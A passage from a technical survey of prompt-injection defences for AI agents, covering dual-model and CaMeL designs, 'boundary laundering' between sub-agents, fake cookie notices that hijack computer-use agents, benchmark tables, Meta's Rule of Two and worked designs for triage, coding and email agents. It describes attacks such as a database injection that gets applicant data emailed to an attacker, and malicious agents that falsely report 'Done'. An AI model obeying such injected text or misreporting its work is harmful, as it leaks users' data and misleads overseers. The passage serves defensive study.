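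| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | The answer about the attacker's own document |
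| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The values |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values, within the limits of the policies |
| Context minimization | The system turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt before writing an answer | The query |

The last pattern deals with a malicious or pasted request, not with what the agent reads. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the chatbot looks up current offers and then writes its reply without the customer's message in its prompt.

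Map-reduce shows how much protection a restricted answer can give. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. An ordinary agent reads every file, so an injection in one file could make the agent send out the others. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An injection can still get its own file sent to accounting, but the attacker could have done the same by putting a fake invoice in the folder.

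Fixing the list of tools in advance gives much less protection if text the agent reads can still determine their arguments. In another of the paper's cases, an assistant that organizes files on a computer commits to only a search command and a move command. An injection could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to have a quarantined model sort each file into one of several fixed categories, so that an injection affects only the file that contains it.

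*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) extends the idea from yes-or-no answers to a short list of data types, including numbers. The quarantined model may return several values at once, but never free text.

Some fields give an attacker more freedom than they seem to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a software agent using someone else's code library should see only a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and not the explanations and examples in the documentation. Willison (2025) doubts that this limit is strict enough, because a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` could mislead an agent into deleting files. Using only lowercase letters and underscores, there are 27<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>43</sup>, possible 30-character names. If the field instead allows only three labels, the developer can consider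 every possible outcome beforehand.

The triage agent could sort issues this way, with a quarantined model choosing one of the three labels and ordinary code applying it. Answering an issue is harder, because a useful reply has to be free text. The planner could post the quarantined model's draft without reading it, but then a stranger might control what the team says in public.

### Trusting a sub-agent's report

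A large agent often hands parts of its work to smaller ones, called sub-agents. This can be a dual-model design if a sub-agent reads the untrusted text and returns only structured facts. But Anthropic warned that the main agent may then trust the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the original page or file.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent separately. They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications, all running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

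The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled the injected text as a value that their planners never saw. The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated that whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

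The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can freely pass along each other's results. Some user request will then let the untrusted data influence an agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The first holds instructions, which the interpreter rejects if they depend on anything a tool returned. The second holds data, which the receiving planner can refer to only by name. The data keeps its labels, so policies still apply in the receiving agent.

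To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models.

| Protection | Average attack success | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. The low rate in the middle row is only mildly reassuring, because the attacks were fixed in advance and hadn't been written to exploit this weakness. Closing it with multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by only a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

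### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL suits tools with clear names and predictable results, which an agent that operates a computer through its screen doesn't have. The agent clicks at a position, looks at what happened and decides what to do next, so hiding the screen from the planner seems to make the job impossible.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another call checks whether the description matches an expected condition, such as a visible cookie notice, and the interpreter takes the matching path. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Each run left roughly half of the program unused.

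They tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in browsers, office software and other applications. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defense, the protected agent succeeded 28% of the time when given one try. The paper's headline figure of 57% is the share of tasks where at least one of five tries worked. A deployed agent would need a way to tell which try had succeeded, and attempting a task such as sending an email five times could itself do harm. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

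Branch steering is a bigger danger here than in a text-based agent. Almost every web task includes a step that dismisses cookie notices, so an attacker can predict it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The vision model found it, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker had chosen, as the program allowed. A CaMeL policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at a given position might dismiss a notice, delete a file or confirm a payment.

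Two added checks didn't solve the problem. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, but it missed the fake notice in some types of advertisement. The other consulted a second model, which had trouble telling the fake notice from a real one. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels defeated both checks.

### Plans that change midway

Some tasks can't be planned in advance, even if the plan has many branches. If the triage agent has to repair a broken build, each fix may reveal another error. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in *AgentDyn*, all of which require replanning. But a planner that reads error messages to revise its plan may be reading text an attacker wrote.

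Revising the plan before any tool runs avoids this risk, because no untrusted text has been read yet. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's program into a formal model and check it against rules about the order of events, such as "obtain approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If the program breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the failure and tries again. The method could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools in advance, but the other six depended on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a file.

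Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) let the planner revise a plan during the work but limit the information it receives about a failure. Their system, *Kaer*, which isn't built on CaMeL, coordinates several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that can't finish its part must choose a reason, such as "access denied" or "information not found", from a fixed list. The planner gets that reason but none of the agent's own words. It can then repair the plan with seven operations, including retrying a step, assigning it to another agent or adding a new one. Ordinary code checks the repaired plan against the user's permissions before work resumes.

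They wrote 14 tasks that can't be completed without replanning and ran 820 attack trials. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (no defense) | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve (an earlier defense) | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Kaer, with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Kaer, with fixed reasons | 92.3% | 64.3% |

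The last two rows isolate the effect of the fixed list. It blocked many more attacks but also removed information the planner needed. If an agent finds that a missing revenue figure is on a particular web page, the message "information not found" leaves out which page. Each task ran only five times, so the completion rates are imprecise. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer did worse on both measures, blocking 79.9% of attacks and completing 41.4% of tasks.

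Most of the remaining attacks didn't involve replanning. A malicious agent could report success and put an injection in its results, which the next agent read and followed. The malicious agent could also do no work and answer "Done". Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each result, which raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% when the attacker always reported success. The checking model still reads text written by the attacker, who can try to fool it.

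A plan may also depend on something the agent read on an earlier day. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If Tuesday's planner reads the saved invoice, an injection in it can take effect. Their system stores the invoice with its labels and shows later planners only a description of it. The planner gets one attempt at each request, and if the plan fails a label check, the task stops.

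With those checks on, no standard attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with linked requests. But clean utility on AgentDojo was only 29.0%, down from 53.0%, and on the linked version it was 35.3%, down from 62.5%. Most of the loss occurred because the checks rejected plans that used a tool's output in an important action, such as paying a saved invoice.

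## Comparing the controls and choosing a combination

Most of the results so far come from tasks that an agent could plan from the user's request alone. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something new. Real work is often less predictable, and a defense that barely interferes with a short, planned task can make an open-ended one impossible.

### What the defenses cost in open-ended work

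*AgentDyn*, the harder benchmark from February 2026, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases across online shopping, GitHub and daily life. An average task takes seven steps across three applications. In every task, the agent must replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox, or GitHub may reject a push with a message to pull the latest changes first.

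The paper's main results use four older models, including GPT-4o, because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack. An appendix covers eight more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the table compares with GPT-4o. The table also includes DRIFT, a defense that makes a plan from the user's request and uses a model to evaluate any departure from it.

| Defense | GPT-4o, clean utility | GPT-4o, attack success | Sonnet 4.5, clean utility | Sonnet 4.5, attack success |
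|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 68.3% | 0.4% |
| PromptGuard | 60.0% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protect AI's detector and PIGuard blocked nearly all legitimate work along with the attacks, because a helpful instruction in a tool result looks much like an injection. PromptGuard did little harm when there was no attack, but it discarded the whole tool result when there was one. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut utility under attack from 70.7% to 41.4%. Progent had trouble writing rules for so many tools, and errors in them accumulated until it had blocked almost every tool the agent still needed.

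The Sonnet 4.5 results weaken the case for adding a filter. With no defense, the model completed more tasks than any agent in the main results. PIGuard lowered its attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points and its clean utility by 58 points. But the attack was static, and by the paper's own account, its attacks are weak against recent models. Hand-written adaptive attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5. A capable model can also be vulnerable. Kimi K2.5 also completed 71.7% of the clean tasks, but about 12% of attacks against it succeeded.

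The benchmark may overstate how much these defenses would reduce an agent's usefulness in practice. Its designers told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents that stopped to ask did worse, but a deployed agent could ask. Some of the "helpful" instructions would also make a careful person hesitate. In one, a friend's email suggests entering the user's shopping-account address on a discount site. An agent that declines may fail the task, even though declining could be sensible.

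### Why CaMeL completed nothing

*AgentDyn* attributes CaMeL's score of zero to its design, which commits to a program before the agent has seen anything. Another possible explanation is that CaMeL lacked suitable policies and may have blocked legitimate calls. Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. The score may therefore be poor evidence of how a properly configured version would perform.

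A later test helps separate the two explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, ran CaMeL's official code on AgentDyn, changing only a model name, and CaMeL again completed none of the 60 tasks. They also gave it the benchmark's 28 attack goals as ordinary user requests. It completed 13, while the undefended agent completed all 28.

CaMeL was therefore working, at least on direct requests. Better policies and fuller tool descriptions might have fixed some of the other 15. But a policy can only allow or refuse a call already in the program. It can't add a step the planner didn't foresee, so good policies alone probably wouldn't raise the score on open-ended tasks much.

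### What the reruns found

Ma and colleagues' team shares three members with AgentDyn's, while Wang and colleagues work independently of both. All three teams measured clean utility with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | *AgentDyn* | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Protect AI | 1.7% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 25.0% | Not tested |
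| Progent | 6.7% | Below 7% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | Not tested | 0% |

One task is worth 1.7 points, so the results are nearly identical except for PIGuard's. Some of the defenses do worse against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues' search raised the attack success rate against Protect AI's detector from 8.2% to 19.1%, and an agent with that detector completed almost none of the user's tasks.

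ROPE, which checks the source of each sensitive argument, lost much less. Its designers reported 36.7% clean utility and 0.3% attack success with GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues measured 30.0% and 4.3%, but they set the rules with GPT-5, whereas ROPE's designers had used Claude Opus 4.8. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, ROPE cut attack success from 32.1% to 4.5% and clean utility from 68.3% to 45.0%. With both models, it preserved the most utility under attack among the published defenses that kept attack success below 5%.

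Wang and colleagues got better results by having GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the program around the agent. They based further changes only on versions that retained at least 80% of the original's successes. The version they selected reached 46.7% clean utility with 3.0% attack success on GPT-4o-mini, and 65.0% clean utility with 0.9% attack success on Qwen3.5.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the search used the same benchmark tasks as the final test. The test on Qwen3.5 changed the model but kept those tasks. With that model, the program failed against 15 of the 82 adaptive attacks found during the search, or 18%.

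### The controls against the four tests of maturity

| Control | On by default? | Holds whatever the model does? | Has it faced informed attackers? | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist behind a proxy | In several products; off in others | Yes for the destination; no for whose account receives the data | Yes; researchers got data out of real products through permitted destinations | Small when destinations are known; large for open web research |
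| Filter on tool results | In Claude Code's auto mode on some plans; optional in Microsoft's and Google's products | No | Yes; most published filters did badly | From almost nothing to almost everything |
| Trained resistance | Yes; it comes with the model | No | Yes; recent models do much better, but attacks still succeed | Apparently small |
| Source tags | No | Yes, if the labels and rules are right | Some; rewording achieved little, but few tests attacked the labels | From a few points to more than half of the tasks |
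| Dual-model design | No | Yes for the plan; no for the values in it | Some; fake cookie notices and messages between agents got past it | 7 points in CaMeL's own test; everything on AgentDyn |

No control passes all four tests. The allowlist best combines a firm guarantee with wide availability, but the size of its drawbacks is a matter of judgment, because none of the AgentDyn comparisons included an allowlist. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, warns that a tight allowlist conflicts directly with research, browsing and the use of new services. Maintaining separate lists for many agents also takes ongoing work.

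Defaults for outbound control are becoming easier to enforce. GitHub's *Enterprise managed sandbox in Copilot for JetBrains* (2026) describes a public preview in which administrators set file and network access centrally. Their restrictions override a developer's settings and lock the affected controls in the editor.

The table suggests an order for adding controls. A developer should first remove any channel the task can do without, then put fixed limits on the rest. Choosing a resistant model comes next, because it protects against attacks that use permitted actions and little ordinary work is lost. A filter should come last, after a trial on the team's own tasks, because the amount of ordinary work lost to filtering varies so much. Tags and dual-model designs are worth adding when an agent must combine untrusted text with serious actions and its tasks are predictable enough to write rules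 for.

### Tags and dual-model designs in shipped products

McKerchar reported that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, citing Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Microsoft and GitHub have come closest, but their versions are experimental or partial.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes both source tags and a quarantined model. Once a developer turns the feature on, the framework by default hides untrusted tool results from the main model and uses the quarantined model to answer questions about them. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-ups.

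GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps a single label for everything the agent has read. It is a finished product, but its experimental tags cover only some tools. In Costa and colleagues' tests, using a single label halved GPT-4o's clean utility.

Adding support for other tools takes work, which helps explain the slow adoption. For each tool added to Microsoft's experimental labeling gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels from tools' existing descriptions, such as whether a tool only reads data. This would save effort but block more legitimate work.

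GitHub's Agentic Workflows uses a simpler kind of source tag. Its integrity filter checks who wrote an issue, pull request or comment and whether the project has merged it. A gateway removes anything below a chosen trust level before the model reads it, and logs the removal. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists the levels, from merged code, through content from owners, members and collaborators, down to content from people with no history on the project. The filter doesn't have to recognize an injection, but it also removes every honest report from an author below the chosen level.

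### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which channel to remove. Until someone can reliably detect injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access private data and communicate with outsiders, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. For an email assistant, a developer could limit incoming mail to trusted senders, keep the assistant away from real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new.

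The third property makes the rule broader than Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. For example, the rule also applies when an attacker tricks an agent into deleting files, even if no data leaves. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this change and called the rule the best practical advice available while reliable defenses don't exist.

Willison soon added an objection, quoted in an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marks as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things, but that combination can cause harm without any private data. A hijacked triage agent with no access to secrets could still recommend malware under the team's name. Making an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

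The rule also applies to one session at a time, but an agent's saved notes carry over between sessions. An agent could save a note from a malicious page in a session without private data, then load it in a later session that has private data and can send email. Each session appears to meet the rule, but the two together make the attack possible. McKerchar advises treating every write to memory as a security event and logging it.

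Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session, for instance by browsing first and then gaining access to internal systems with communication disabled. The web text remains in the prompt after the switch. Disabling communication prevents a leak, but the agent can still damage any internal system it can write to, so starting a new session without the web text is safer.

Approval fatigue is another weakness, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule is more useful for deciding which capabilities to remove from an agent than for certifying that the agent is safe without them.

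### The issue-triage agent

The triage agent has to read strangers' issues, and its work appears in public, so the team should remove its access to private data. The agent gets a token for one public repository. Its credentials stay outside the container, and it shares no storage with other jobs.

Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered an Agentic Workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Limiting the workflow to its own repository would have been enough to stop the attack.

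Willison's objection still applies because the agent reads untrusted text and changes something, so the team should restrict the changes too. A quarantined model can read each issue and choose one of three labels, which ordinary code then applies. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a suitable way to handle writes. The agent has no write permission and submits structured requests, and separate jobs carry out only the types of action the developer declared. For replies, the agent can write drafts for a maintainer to edit and post. None of this requires open web access, so the team can keep the network off except for connections to GitHub and the model.

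GitHub's integrity filter is a poor fit for this agent, which is meant to handle reports from strangers. The filter's triage example admits issues only from trusted contributors. The filter would suit a second agent that fixes bugs. A maintainer would read the issue, describe the bug in their own words, and start the second agent, which would see only text from the project's owners, members and collaborators. The team would lose automatic bug reproduction and have to do more by hand, but a stranger's text would never reach an agent that can push code.

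An attacker can still get an issue mislabeled or put a misleading claim in a draft. GitHub's *Example* warns in its guide to maintaining repositories that opening many issues can also run up the bill, because each one can start the agent.

Some failures would show up in the logs as a refused connection, a request for an undeclared action, or a burst of issues from new accounts. The team can also put a fake credential in the container and set an alert for any attempt to send or use it. Wrong labels are harder to notice. A maintainer who checks a random sample each week would probably spot widespread mislabeling but miss a single security report labeled as a question. Security reports therefore need a private route that doesn't depend on the agent.

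### A coding agent confined to a private repository

This agent has to read private code and push changes, so the team should remove as much untrusted content as it can. The team can turn off web fetching, disconnect public issue trackers and supply packages from an internal mirror with pinned versions. Meta describes a similar coding agent that filters its sources by author, with a process for people to restore material the filter wrongly excluded.

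Some outside text will still get in through packages and pasted customer reports. GitHub's integrity filter would not catch a pasted injection, because it treats everything in a private repository as approved.

The team should therefore assume that an injection will occasionally reach the agent and rely on outbound limits to contain it. These limits are a small burden here because the agent needs to reach only the code host, the package mirror and its language model. The proxy has to check accounts as well as domains, or the agent could use an attacker's credential to push the private code to another repository on the same host. The agent's own token should work only for this repository, and branch rules should keep the agent from changing the main branch. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without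 establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

Source tags would add little unless the team could label pasted and third-party text separately. A detector could mistake the repository's own build instructions for an attack. If the agent needs documentation from the web, a separate agent without access to the repository can collect it in notes, which a developer can read before passing them on.

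The main remaining risk is bad code, which no network rule would block. The team needs tests and careful human review, with a second reviewer for login code, build scripts and dependencies.

Attempts to steal data would show up as refused connections, unusually large uploads or reads of credential files. McKerchar points out that existing security software can detect many of these, provided it covers the machines and containers where agents run. A change to a build script during an unrelated task is another warning sign. A subtle flaw in the code may give no warning until a reviewer or an attacker finds it.

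### A browsing assistant with access to email

A browsing assistant with email has all three of Meta's properties. It reads web pages and emails written by strangers, has access to a private mailbox, and can send data out by email or by opening a web address. Training the model to resist malicious instructions is not enough to make the assistant safe, because an attacker can send many messages and needs only one to work.

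Open web access is the best channel to remove from any session that has read email. A research session can browse freely in a browser with no saved logins, and the user decides what to copy from it. An email session can read the mailbox and prepare replies, but it can't load external images or open a web address the agent has composed. Meta applies a similar restriction to a travel assistant, which may open only addresses returned by trusted sources. The two sessions should not automatically share saved notes.

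The assistant still needs a way to reply. A separate program can hold the mail credential and give the assistant one tool, which creates a draft with fields for the recipient, text and attachments, so the assistant never writes the network request. The program shows the user the exact recipient and contents before sending. With source tags, it can skip this approval when every recipient is already allowed to read all the material behind the reply. To keep approvals rare, McKerchar suggests allowing safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare, irreversible ones.

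A quarantined model can handle narrow requests, such as finding a proposed meeting time. It helps less with a request like "deal with my inbox", because the emails determine what the assistant should do. The user would have to break that request into smaller ones or approve more of the steps, and may decide the assistant no longer saves much time.

A false summary can still mislead the user, and a message to a permitted recipient can do harm, as the resignation letter in OpenAI's test did. A tired user may also approve a bad draft. The clearest warning signs would be a draft to someone outside the conversation, an attachment nobody requested, or a blocked web address containing words from a private email. A false summary would produce none of these signs, so the assistant should link each important claim to the original email, and the user should open that email before paying a bill or changing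 an account number.
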